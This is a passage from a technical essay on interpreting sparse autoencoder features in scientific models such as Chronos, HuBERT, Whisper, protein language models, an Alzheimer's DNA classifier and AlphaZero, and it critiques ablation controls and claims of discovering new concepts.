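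The scores can also favour features that already have names. Suppose a feature is active on one histidine in 300, and the describer writes "activates on histidine". Researchers score this description by simulation on ten stretches of 64 residues. Five are the feature's strongest examples, each with one active histidine and one inactive one. The other five are random stretches, each with one inactive histidine. The description predicts activity at all 15 histidines, and the feature is active at 5 of them, which gives a correlation of 0.57. Over all proteins, the correlation would be about 0.06.

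A description that names only the familiar part of a feature can get a respectable score, because the unfamiliar part may hardly affect the result. Jedryszek and Crook studied ten Boltz-1 features that respond to an amino acid only in particular surroundings. They scored the prediction that each feature is active wherever its amino acid appears. The median correlation was 0.47 on a mixture of top and random examples, about three times the average for GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 neurons, but only 0.08 on random examples alone.

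CLAP introduces a similar bias for sound. It was trained on recordings paired with text, which did little to teach it to separate sounds that people describe in the same words. Faisal and colleagues named only the 5,000 features whose top clips CLAP scored as most alike compared with their weakest ones. If a feature represents a quality that captions rarely mention, its top clips may sound alike to a listener but get low similarity scores from CLAP. The feature would then be excluded before any describer could name it.

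## Changing a feature to see what it does

Once researchers have a feature's direction, they can remove or amplify the feature and record how the model's output changes, even if nobody has explained it using a database, measurements or a language model. The steering tests on MusicGen, the single-cell ablations in Geneformer and the contact-map tests on ESM-2 all changed features in this way. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) describes a method for CLIP, a model that can classify images. The method amplifies whichever features are already active for each image, so nobody has to pick out a feature or know what any of them means.

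Changing a feature also helps show whether it causes an output or only accompanies it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared a coefficient that can be used to pick out important features with the measured effect of steering them. Across four settings, the typical coefficient was about 130 to 400 times as large as the effect. In 21% to 50% of cases, depending on the setting, the coefficient also had the wrong sign, so amplifying the feature pushed the output in the opposite direction from the one the coefficient implied.

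### What a sound test has to rule out

Almost any change to a network's activations will change its output, so an effect means little without something to compare it with.

The SAE's reconstruction error can be mistaken for an effect of the feature. To ablate a feature, researchers often rebuild the activations from the other features and put the result back into the network. If the feature has score zⱼ and direction dⱼ, this changes the activations by (x̂ − x) − zⱼdⱼ. The term zⱼdⱼ is the feature's contribution, but x̂ − x is the reconstruction error, which is the same whichever feature they remove. In the toy SAE with two neurons, only feature C is active for the activations (2, 4), and the SAE reconstructs them as (2.64, 3.52). Ablating the inactive feature A this way would still change the activations and could make the output worse.

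Subtracting zⱼdⱼ from the original activations avoids this problem. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) does this for image features. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) steers in a similar way, adding a feature's direction to the activations without rebuilding them.

The length of a steering vector also matters. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) describes steering a Qwen language model with vectors of length 1,000, although the model's activations averaged about 840 in length while it was writing. Adding a vector longer than the activation could disrupt the output whatever the vector's direction, so the experiment also included 50 vectors of the same length in random directions.

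Random directions are a fairly weak control, because SAE features lie along directions in which the activations vary and most random directions do not. Other features from the same SAE make a stricter comparison. In *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), removing the 50 features that mattered most to a classifier of human actions cut its accuracy from 19.1% to 16.3%, while removing 50 random features left it at 19.2%. Ideally, the control features should be active about as often as the feature under study, because most features are inactive on most inputs and subtracting an inactive feature changes nothing.

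A good test also measures what else changes. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) distinguishes between how stable a feature's effect is across contexts and how far the effect spreads through the rest of the model. If a feature makes a speech model whisper in one sentence and stutter in the next, a single description is unlikely to fit it.

Because SAEs differ between training runs, researchers may also want to know whether an effect depends on one run. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* pairs each feature with one from an SAE that started from a different random seed. It ablates the two features separately and compares how the model's output changes on 5,000 photographs. This check works equally well for features with and without names.

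### Which features Chronos depends on

Mishra's ablations of the forecasting model Chronos show why these controls matter. At each of three layers in the encoder, the part of the model that reads past values, Mishra rebuilt the activations with the SAE and measured how much the forecast error rose on readings from electrical transformers. The error measure was the continuous ranked probability score, which compares a forecast's whole range of predicted values with what happened. Lower scores are better. Mishra also removed 64 features cumulatively, in order of their estimated contribution.

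| Encoder layer | Features labelled | Most common label | Median rise in error | Largest rise | Error during cumulative removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | high frequency | 0.95 | 26.32 | 7.05 to 21.54 |
| 11 | 25.8% | upward level shift | 1.26 | 38.61 | 2.61 to 25.32 |
| 23 | 59.8% | seasonality | 2.98 | 11.65 | 3.62 to 2.73 |

Mishra concludes that every ablated feature matters, because the error rose in all 392 experiments. A larger run on layer 23 casts doubt on this. Ablating each of 200 features separately raised the error by 2.37 on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.03. But ablating the 200 cumulatively barely changed the error, which went from 3.59 to 3.58. The effects of 200 different features would probably vary more than this, and if removing any one of them did so much damage, removing them all should have raised the error too.

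Reconstruction error would explain both results. Suppose that the unmodified model has an error of about 1.2 and that passing its activations through the SAE adds about 2.4. Ablating any single feature would then appear to raise the error by about 2.4, even if the feature does nothing, and the error in the cumulative test would start at about 3.6 and stay there. Measuring the error with the SAE in place and no feature removed would settle the question, but Mishra does not report it. Without that measurement, the 392 increases are not good evidence that all of these features affect the forecasts.

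The differences between features in the same layer are more reliable, since the reconstruction error is the same for all of them. Removing feature 4616 in layer 11 raised the forecast error by 38.61, about 30 times the layer's median. Chronos therefore seems to depend heavily on a few features in its early and middle layers. But the effects of removing features do not simply add up. Removing 64 features of layer 11 together brought the forecast error to 25.32, a smaller increase than removing feature 4616 alone caused.

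Mishra also concludes that Chronos relies more on detecting abrupt changes than on recognising repeating cycles. Layer 11 had the largest effects, and its labels include 1,024 upward level shifts but only 45 seasonal patterns. This argument links labels to effects only for the layer as a whole. Mishra gives no label for feature 4616, and about three quarters of the layer's features are unlabelled. A better test would compare the effects of level-shift and seasonal features that are in the same layer and active about as often.

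The claim that importance falls as the share of labelled features rises is also weak. It fits layers 11 and 23, but layer 5 has by far the fewest labels yet a lower average effect than layer 23 (3.05 against 3.73).

### Why erasing a vowel takes a thousand features

In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) studied Whisper, which transcribes speech, and HuBERT, which learns from recordings by predicting hidden segments. They trained an SAE with 6,144 features on each of the 12 encoder layers of both models. To test whether the same features appeared across random seeds, they compared features from different runs and counted two as a match if both were active in more than half of the moments when either was.

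They report that over 50% of features recur between seeds, but this holds only in some late layers. They compared seeds only for HuBERT. On speech, 7% of features recurred in layer 1, 48% in layer 7, 70% in layer 10 and 51% in layer 12. On everyday sounds, the share never exceeded 44%.

Aparin and colleagues then tried to erase single vowels from HuBERT's features, using recordings of five people pronouncing letters of the alphabet. They ranked the features by how well each one distinguished the letter A, removed them in that order, and repeatedly retrained a classifier to see which vowels it could still recognise. After 1,152 removals, or 19% of the features, it could hardly recognise A at all, but it still recognised the other vowels well until more than 27% of the features were gone. The paper's abstract gives 19% to 27% as the share of features that must be removed to erase a concept,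 but in this experiment 27% is the point at which recognition of the other vowels starts to get worse. The gap between the two figures is evidence that the features for A are partly separate from those for other vowels.

In another test, one or two features were enough to recognise a vowel. These results are compatible if a few features carry a lot of information about the vowel and many others each carry a little. Suppose one feature separates A from the other vowels by 4 standard deviations, and 1,000 others separate them by only 0.1 each. If the scores are normally distributed and both classes are equally common, the strong feature alone is right 98% of the time and each weak one 52% of the time. But if the weak features vary independently, their sum separates the classes by 0.1 × √1000, or about 3.2 standard deviations, and is right 94% of the time. Removing only the strong feature would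 therefore reduce accuracy very little. To bring accuracy down to 60%, the researchers would also have to remove all but about 26 of the weak ones.

The count also depends on the classifier. The 19% figure comes from one with no penalty on large weights, which can use very faint traces. With a standard penalty, removing 160 to 400 features (about 3% to 6%) was enough. Aparin and colleagues prefer the stricter test, without the penalty, but warn that it is numerically unstable because they had more features than training recordings. Both versions measure what a new classifier can recover from HuBERT's features, and HuBERT itself may not use all of it.

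It is therefore misleading to treat labels as an inventory with one concept per feature. Deleting the best feature for A does not delete the vowel, even if that feature deserves the label "A". Many of the other thousand features probably respond more strongly to something else, such as a speaker's voice or a neighbouring sound, so their labels would not mention A. A label describes what a feature responds to most, and can leave out weak information that matters when many features are added together. Some familiar sounds, including breathing and animal noises, had no reliable feature of their own. Aparin and colleagues contrast speech with text, where removing tens of features can be enough to erase a concept such as gender.

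Information spread across many features is less of an obstacle when researchers want to change a model's behaviour, because they can adjust many features at once. Whisper sometimes detects speech in recordings that contain none. Aparin and colleagues trained a classifier to predict these errors from the SAE features, took the 100 features with the largest weights, and adjusted each one in the direction opposite to the sign of its weight. They did not need to know what any of the 100 represented. False detections fell from 37% to 11%, averaged over three collections of non-speech recordings, while the word error rate on real speech rose only from 5.1% to 5.5%.

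Roughly a quarter of that improvement came from passing the activations through the SAE, which reduced false detections to about 30% even without steering. A simpler steering vector, computed without an SAE, reduced them to about 22%. Aparin and colleagues do not report what happens when they steer 100 random features.

Pushing three times as hard cut false detections to between 0% and 3%, but it raised the word error rate to 98.4%, so Whisper got almost every word wrong. The researchers measured false detections using Whisper's "no speech" probability, and they note that steering barely changed this probability on real speech. A test that used only this number could have missed the damage.

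Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*, found similar side effects in five audio codecs, programs that compress speech and then rebuild it. To change a speaker's apparent gender, age or accent, they suppressed the 30 features most typical of one group of speakers and boosted the 30 most typical of another. A separate classifier judged the rebuilt speech. After this steering, it classified female voices as male on all five codecs, but the reverse worked strongly on only three. Age was harder to change. The classifier estimated the young speakers' average age as 28 in the original recordings. Steering raised this to 52 on the codec SpeechTokenizer, but on EnCodec it never made them seem older than they did without steering.

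Only the Mimi codec was tested with a control, in which steering random features produced smaller shifts than steering the chosen ones. Steering generally raised word errors and lowered sound quality, so the chosen features evidently encode more than the speaker's traits.

### Choosing features by statistics alone

About 30% of the residues in human proteins lie in disordered regions, which do not fold into a fixed shape, so descriptions based on shape are of little use for them. In *Generative Modeling of Intrinsically Disordered Protein Regions by Reinforcing Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Liu, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to generate such regions and an SAE with 16,384 features to analyse the model. They wanted to design regions that gather in a particular compartment of the cell, such as the nucleolus, where the cell assembles ribosomes. They selected features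 by enrichment, without describing them first.

1. Collect disordered regions from human proteins known to gather in the compartment, and 100,000 other disordered regions for comparison.
2. For each feature, find the share p of the compartment's regions in which it is active, and the share q of the comparison regions.
3. Compute the log odds ratio, log₂ of [p / (1 − p)] / [q / (1 − q)].
4. Discard features whose enrichment could easily be chance or that are active in fewer than 5% of the compartment's regions, and keep the 30 with the highest ratios.

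If a feature is active in 40% of nucleolus regions and 4% of other regions, its odds of being active are 0.667 and 0.042. The first is 16 times the second, so the base-2 log odds ratio is 4.

Liu and colleagues then trained the model further, rewarding it for generating sequences that activated as many of the 30 features as possible. Across eight design tasks, the new sequences activated 90% of their target features on average, compared with 24% for ordinary steering. As a control, they repeated the training with three random sets of 30 features per task. They also scrambled the amino acids in the designed sequences, which keeps the composition but destroys the pattern. The table gives scores from ProtGPS, a program that predicts on a scale from 0 to 1 how likely a protein is to gather in a compartment.

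| Target compartment | Before training | Random features | Chosen features | Chosen features, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleolus | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Chromosome | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| Nuclear speckle | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Nuclear pore complex | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Stress granule | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| P-body | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.33 |

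The chosen features clearly beat random ones for five of the six compartments. The comparison somewhat favours the chosen features, because the model learned to activate 69% to 99% of them but only 55% to 61% of the random ones. But this probably doesn't explain a gap as large as 0.99 to 0.17. For the first four compartments in the table, scrambling the amino acids lowered the score considerably, so their order mattered as well as the mixture.

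The method failed on P-bodies, small bodies in the cytoplasm that help to control and break down messenger RNA. The designed sequences scored 0.05, lower than before the training. The random sets averaged 0.27, but their scores varied so much between runs that they may be no better than the untrained model. For stress granules, the chosen features raised the score to 0.32, but scrambling the sequences raised it further to 0.68. The gain seems to have come from the right mixture of amino acids, and the patterns that the training added lowered the score.

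The P-body features failed at least partly because they were not specific to P-bodies. Enrichment finds features that are more common in a group than in the background, and P-body regions share many charged features with nucleolus regions. The designs scored highly for the nucleolus, and a second program, DeepLoc, scored them much higher for the nucleus (0.81) than for the cytoplasm (0.21). When Liu and colleagues used only features that no other compartment shared, the P-body score rose to 0.32 and the cytoplasm score to 0.65. With a label such as "run of charged residues", they might have noticed this problem before any training.

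All of these results are predictions, and nobody has yet tested the designs in cells. ProtGPS was also trained on the proteins whose regions were used to select features, so its scores are partly circular. DeepLoc is a more independent check, but it can confirm only the broad location.

### What an effect does not explain

Researchers can change a feature that has no label, but they still need words or a measuring instrument to describe the effect, and the instrument they choose can miss a lot. Liu and colleagues also trained their model to maximise the ProtGPS score directly, and it reached at least 0.98 for every compartment. But its sequences for the nuclear pore complex scored only 0.12 on a disorder predictor, where anything above 0.5 counts as disordered. The ProtGPS score did not show that these sequences were probably no longer the disordered regions the researchers had set out to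 design.

The difficulty is greater for a feature that matches no known concept. Researchers can measure the total size of its effect without choosing a concept, as *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* does, but this shows only how much the output changed. To learn what changed, they have to pick a property to measure, such as pitch, laughter or location in the cell. If the feature controls a property they don't measure, they may find a large change that they cannot describe.

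Knowing a feature's effect is also not enough to predict when the feature will be active. That depends on the SAE's encoder, which *Steering LLMs?* (2026) cautions may respond to more than the signal of interest. Steering uses only the feature's direction, which comes from the decoder. In the toy SAE, changing the encoder row for C would change which inputs make C active, but adding five units of C would still turn (3, 0) into (6, 4).

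*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* argues that a label based on a feature's strongest examples may describe when the feature is active but not what it causes. A full explanation therefore has to pass both tests that Huang and colleagues set for neurons, one on inputs and one on effects. Ablation shows that feature 4616 matters a great deal to Chronos, but an engineer with only that result could not predict whether the feature would be active on a new temperature curve.

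## Scientific findings drawn from model features

Ablation and steering show what a feature does inside a model, but the model may be wrong about the world. Suppose a network diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays, and one of its features responds to the lettering that one hospital prints on its images. If that hospital treats the sickest patients, the feature could reappear in every training run and strongly affect the diagnosis, but doctors would learn nothing about pneumonia from it. To find out whether a feature tracks something real, researchers have to turn it into a claim about the world and test that claim on data that didn't come from the model.

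Researchers can test a feature without labelling it, for instance by recording its score for patients at other hospitals and checking whether it still predicts who is ill. A more useful test is to replace the feature with something people can measure directly. If that measurement also predicts the illness, the finding no longer depends on the model or the SAE, and other scientists can look for its cause. But researchers first have to work out what to measure, and they might not be able to if they lack the concept.

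### Discovering concepts and acting on them

Peng and colleagues describe two large comparisons from 2025 in which simpler methods matched or beat SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues tested classifiers on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers given SAE features did no better than those given the language model's own activations. Wu and colleagues compared methods on 500 concepts. Four simpler methods detected the concepts better than the SAE did, and both prompting and fine-tuning were better at steering the model. After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority.

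In all of these tasks, the researcher starts with a concept and wants to detect or produce it. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are better suited to questions whose answer is a concept, such as what makes people click on a news headline. Movva and colleagues studied this question by training an SAE on numerical representations of headlines, selecting the features that predicted clicks, and having a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis of the form "headlines about this get more clicks". The method produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than the other methods tested, which included asking a language model directly, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

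Peng and colleagues offer reasons for both sets of results. An SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activations, so a classifier that uses the originals has an advantage. Prompting is a strong alternative to steering because developers train language models to follow instructions. But neither prompting nor a classifier trained on the original activations helps a researcher who doesn't know which concept to ask for. There are far too many possible concepts to test one by one, and an SAE reduces them to a list of features that a computer can rank by how well each predicts the outcome.

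Unreliable features are also less of a problem for discovery. A feature that misses half of the headlines expressing surprise is a poor detector of surprise, but it can still lead researchers to hypothesize that surprise is related to clicks. They can then test this without the feature's activations, by labeling every headline for surprise and comparing the labels with the clicks. This test should rule out false leads.

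Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher could not have specified it in advance as the answer. Such a concept may still be familiar, since someone can know what surprise is without knowing that it predicts clicks. Their argument is therefore about finding which concepts matter, and it doesn't show that SAEs can supply concepts people lack. The step in which a language model describes the feature also assumes that a description exists.

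A critic could accept the distinction but still think that the most important problems, such as controlling a language model's behaviour, involve known concepts. The argument would then give little reason to do more research on SAEs. Peng and colleagues reply that many questions in medicine, social science and the auditing of AI systems require unknown concepts, and they acknowledge that SAEs have had some success with known ones. However, they drew the distinction after both sets of results were available, so it would be more convincing if it also predicted the results of new comparisons.

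### A blood test for Alzheimer's disease

Dying cells release pieces of DNA into the blood. Inside a cell, DNA winds around protein spools called nucleosomes, and enzymes cut it mostly between them. A typical piece therefore has about 167 base pairs, of which 147 were wound around a spool and the rest connected that spool to the next. The exact length depends on how the cell packed its DNA and how it died. The pieces also carry methyl groups, chemical marks that help regulate genes and vary by cell type.

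*Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* (Niki, Nalmpantis and colleagues, 2025) presents Pleiades, a model of human DNA and its methyl groups from the company Prima Mente. The largest version has 7 billion parameters. To detect Alzheimer's disease, Prima Mente trained a second network that combines Pleiades' representations of a person's DNA fragments into one prediction. This network was trained on data from 81 people in an Oxford study, about half of whom had an Alzheimer's diagnosis.

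In January 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire published *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, which analyzes how the system makes this prediction.

1. They trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to read known properties of single fragments from Pleiades' last layer. The probes recovered a fragment's methylation and length accurately, but did less well with its place in the genome.
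2. To see which information the diagnosis depends on, they trained an SAE on the same layer and estimated each feature's influence from how sensitive the diagnosis was to small changes in it. Nine features accounted for most of the performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.
3. They computed seven statistics of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome. One was the share of fragments too short to wrap fully around a nucleosome.
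4. They repeatedly resampled the 81 people and kept the statistics that were useful in at least 90 of 100 samples. This left 11 of the 2,478 candidates.
5. They trained a logistic regression, which is little more than a weighted sum, on these 11 numbers and tested it on 25 people from a separate study called OPTIMA.

The importance of fragment length surprised the researchers, who had expected methylation to matter most because earlier work had linked it to Alzheimer's.

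They then applied the same selection procedure to methylation and to estimates of which cell types the fragments came from. The table shows each classifier's AUROC, which measures how well it separated patients from people without the disease (0.5 is no better than guessing).

| Information used | AUROC on the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
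| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| Fragment length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Fragment length and cell types | 0.83 | 0.65 to 0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The intervals are wide because the group is small. If 12 of the 25 people were patients, moving one patient from the highest score to the lowest would reduce the AUROC by 0.08. The intervals for fragment length and methylation overlap considerably, so the test suggests but does not prove that fragment length generalizes better to new people. Decoding Bio's newsletter *BioByte 146* reports an AUROC of about 0.82 for Pleiades. Eleven simple numbers may therefore capture most of what the large model uses, though groups of this size can't show whether those numbers leave something out.

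A classifier could also pick up differences in how clinics handled the blood. In *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond*, a review of research on these fragments, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) warn that the type of collection tube, delays in processing and the preparation of DNA for sequencing can all change the measured lengths. The share of short fragments also rises within half an hour of eating. Goodfire ranked the regions within each person instead of using absolute lengths, which removes any shift that affects all regions equally, but not one that affects some regions more than others.

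The test on separate people makes such an error less likely, unless both studies had the same difference in how they handled patients' samples and the others. Goodfire's researchers also tested their final classifier on people with and without Parkinson's disease, where it scored 0.51, no better than guessing. They take this as a sign that the signal is specific to Alzheimer's, but the result does not rule out a handling error, because a quirk in collecting the Alzheimer's samples would probably also be absent from the Parkinson's data. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length might reflect a confounder instead of the disease.

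The biomarker is less novel than the title implies. The same review cites an exploratory 2020 study that compared patients with healthy older people. Both groups had similar total amounts of DNA in their blood, but the patients had less of it in fragments at the usual peak of about 166 base pairs and at another peak near 500. This earlier evidence, found without Pleiades, also makes the link between fragment length and the disease more credible.

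The evidence for the classifier comes entirely from interested parties. Prima Mente is a customer of Goodfire, which published the result on its own website. No outside team appears to have replicated it, and Goodfire says validation in larger groups is under way.

### Predicting the chemistry of unfamiliar enzymes

Outside data can also show whether features help a classifier with cases unlike those in its training data. Hu and colleagues tested this with ESMC, a protein model whose features GPT-5 agents had described in writing. Biochemists sort enzymes into seven broad classes by the type of reaction they catalyse, and divide these into much narrower subclasses. For each of the 60 largest subclasses in their data, Hu and colleagues removed all its enzymes from the training data, trained a simple classifier on the rest to predict the broad class, and tested it on the removed enzymes.

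With the SAE features, the classifier got the broad class right 47.7% of the time. A classifier given only the three-amino-acid runs present in each protein got 26.6%. Accuracy with the SAE features was highest for hydrolases (68.3%) and lowest for isomerases (22.6%), which rearrange the atoms within a molecule. Hu and colleagues suggest that isomerases are harder because they share a kind of reaction but no characteristic catalytic machinery.

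The comparison makes the features look somewhat better than they should, because runs of three amino acids are a weak baseline. In the ordinary test, where the training data included every subclass, they gave the right subclass only 57.3% of the time, far less often than a BLAST search did. Hu and colleagues do not report BLAST's accuracy when a subclass is missing from the training data. They put chance at 14.3%, or one in seven, but hydrolases make up 23% of their data, so always answering "hydrolase" could come close to the baseline's accuracy. An enzyme from a missing subclass may also have relatives in other subclasses of the same broad class, so the classifier could recognise the family without having learned anything general about the chemistry.

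The ordinary test gives clearer evidence that the features add something to BLAST. BLAST found no match for 123 of the 974 test proteins, and for these the SAE classifier's top five predictions included the correct subclass 62.1% of the time. When BLAST did find a match, copying that match's subclass was right about 92% of the time, so the features are most useful for proteins with no recognisable relative in the training data.

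Hu and colleagues also list 169,859 groups of uncharacterised proteins that may be enzymes. They found these groups by searching a public atlas, without using the SAE features, for uncharacterised groups that contain a domain listed in the Pfam database under a name such as "kinase" or "hydrolase". The search therefore relied on names that biologists had already given to parts of the proteins. The paper sorts only 24,567 of the groups into broad classes and does not account for the rest. Hu and colleagues have not validated any of the candidates and offer the list as a starting point for experiments.

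Even if the experiments succeed, they will mostly assign new proteins to existing categories. Hu and colleagues concede that their test with missing subclasses stays within the current classification and may not show whether the method could recognise a truly new kind of chemistry.

### When a finding would need a new concept

The Alzheimer's finding did not require a new concept either. Cancer researchers were already measuring the lengths of DNA fragments in blood, and anyone could have run the same 11-number classifier without Pleiades. But most Alzheimer's researchers had no reason to choose fragment length from a huge number of possible signals, and the model drew attention to it.

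The method also favours findings that involve familiar concepts. Goodfire could build a simple classifier because the nine features correlated with something its researchers knew how to compute. Without such correlations, they would have had no inputs for the logistic regression and probably no finding to publish. Published successes are therefore a biased sample, and they are weak evidence of how many unfamiliar concepts a model contains.

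Suppose that Goodfire had found a feature that predicted Alzheimer's in new groups of people after controlling for length, methylation, cell type and everything else that specialists measure. If the known quantities gave an AUROC of 0.70 and adding the feature raised it to 0.85, the feature would contain predictive information that existing terms don't cover. Researchers might then study the fragments that activate it and find a rule for identifying them, perhaps based on a combination of cuts and methyl groups that nobody had considered. They would need a new term for these fragments. If a second laboratory that had only the rule also reached about 0.85, people would have learned the concept from the model.

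If the rule gave only 0.75, it would capture a third of the improvement. Specialists might try for years and never write a rule that matched the feature, even though the feature kept predicting the disease in new patients. That would be much better evidence for an untranslatable concept than a missing database entry, because the feature would be tracking something real that people had tried and failed to state. Researchers would still have to rule out a confounder, which is harder when nobody can say what the feature responds to.

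None of the findings from biology described so far meets this standard. The annotations that Simon and Zou found missing were new instances of known motifs and domains. Setlur and colleagues described protein shapes that may have no name, but they used familiar measurements and did not show that the shapes predict anything in a laboratory. The closest are the features of unknown function that Adams and colleagues linked to heat stability. To turn one of these features into a new concept, biologists would have to work out what it responds to and show that the known causes of heat stability do not explain it.

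## Teaching people a model's concepts by example

A researcher who cannot say what a feature responds to may still be able to teach it with examples. People learn to recognise a friend's face without a description. A listener who has heard enough Haydn can often identify an unfamiliar piece as his, though they might struggle to explain how. A teacher can check this kind of learning without words, by testing the learner on new examples.

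Teaching by example doesn't require a label or a newly coined word, but it does require examples that the learner can perceive and a way to mark the learner's answers. Protein features often fail the first requirement because biologists can learn so little from reading the letters of a sequence. Board games meet both requirements because players can read a position at a glance and the best programs are strong enough to supply the answers.

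### Finding new concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and plays far better than any person. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) that it had developed many concepts that human players use. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, and tried to teach them to grandmasters. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), gives the full method and results.

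AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that explores possible continuations. The search produces a best line of play and a record of worse ones, and the method uses the difference between them.

1. Take positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program choose different moves. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale of playing strength, so the stronger one would score about 61% against the weaker. Such positions should involve things that AlphaZero learned late in training.
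2. For each position, record the network's activations along the best line and along several worse lines.
3. Find a concept vector v, a list of weights for which the score v · z is higher on the best line than on the worse ones at every step, where z is the list of activations. Among the vectors that do this, choose the one whose weights have the smallest total size, which leaves most of them at zero. (For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.)
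4. Search for other positions in which the same vector separates the best line from a worse one. These are the concept's prototypes, and each can serve as a puzzle with AlphaZero's line as the answer.
5. Discard concepts that another network cannot learn from the prototypes.
6. Discard concepts that human games already contain.

As a toy example of the third step, suppose the network has three neurons. Along the best line the activations are (2, 1, 5) and then (3, 1, 4), and along a worse line they are (1, 1, 5) and then (1, 2, 4). The vector (1, 0, 0) gives scores of 2 and 3 for the best line and 1 and 1 for the worse one, so the first neuron alone is enough to tell the lines apart.

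The student in the fifth step was an earlier version of AlphaZero that understood chess but chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of the test positions. Schut and colleagues trained it on some of a concept's prototypes and tested it on the others. For comparison, they trained another student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved much less. Filtering the concepts this way removed 97.6% of them. The students trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions, so they learned something about good play in general as well as the particular concept.

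To filter for novelty, the researchers ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's games through the network. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions and the human games 7,857. The researchers kept a concept only if its vector was consistently easier to rebuild from the main directions in AlphaZero's games than from those in the human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original concepts after both filters.

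The novelty test measures what grandmasters play, but a player may know an idea and reject it as bad. The test also somewhat favours a finding of novelty, because the vectors came from positions in AlphaZero's own games.

### What four grandmasters learned

The four participants were all grandmasters who had held world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts, which differed between players. They first tried to solve four puzzles per concept, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried four new puzzles per concept. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first or last test. They never named or described a concept to the players. An answer counted as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero's.

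| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster put a bishop on a natural developing square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop further up the board, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, then retreats the bishop to the square the grandmaster chose. A few moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which is 9 points for 6 by the usual count. White stands better because the pawn's advance has exposed Black's king. Without that advance, the same sacrifice would lose. In a second puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares a pawn sacrifice beside White's own king, which the grandmaster called "not natural". The grandmaster solved none of the concept's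 four puzzles before the teaching and two of four afterwards.

The grandmasters described some of the ideas as "clever" and "something new", and one said an idea was hard to spot even after seeing the solution. Schut and colleagues had trouble putting the concepts into words themselves. They describe the one behind these two puzzles as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses for long-term ends, but they warn that this may not capture it and that it isn't clear exactly what the puzzles have in common. The vector may represent a single concept that people can learn before they can state it, or it may group together several kinds of good move with no single idea behind them.

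There are too few scores to settle this. Players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did equally well on 3 and got worse on 2, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. But scores are whole numbers, and 8 rises, 3 ties and 2 falls that average 0.85 must have a standard error of at least about 0.3, which puts the gain less than three standard errors above zero. The gain is still probably more than luck, but the evidence is much weaker than the published standard error would make it.

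The results also don't show which concepts the players learned. Each concept was tested with only four puzzles before the teaching and four after. Even if the teaching had raised a player's chance of solving each puzzle from 25% to 50% for every concept, the player would still show no gain on about four or five of the 13 concepts, which is close to the actual number, five.

A more serious problem is that the experiment with people had no control group. Players might do better in the last test because they had got used to the puzzles, or because they had noticed that the answers were usually surprising moves and started looking for them. Schut and colleagues raise this second possibility, and reply that players at this level look for non-obvious ideas anyway. That is reasonable, but if most of the answers are strange moves, even a grandmaster would benefit from looking harder for them. The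 experiment with student networks had a suitable control, which was training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Another option would be to teach a player concept A and then test both A and an untaught concept B. If the player improved only on A, general practice could not be the reason.

The method also finds only concepts that a sparse vector can represent, and looks for one concept per plan, although a plan may involve several. This limits how much of AlphaZero's knowledge the study could have found, but doesn't cast doubt on what it did find. The researchers call the result a proof of concept, and it supports the modest claim that a dozen or so worked examples can teach leading players some of what AlphaZero knows and they don't, even when the concepts have no names and may be hard to describe.

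### Telling a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina

Neural networks can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which ophthalmologists cannot do. Doctors don't need this skill, but it makes a good test because patients' sex is already on record. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, trained a network to do it and then tried to teach people what it had learned.

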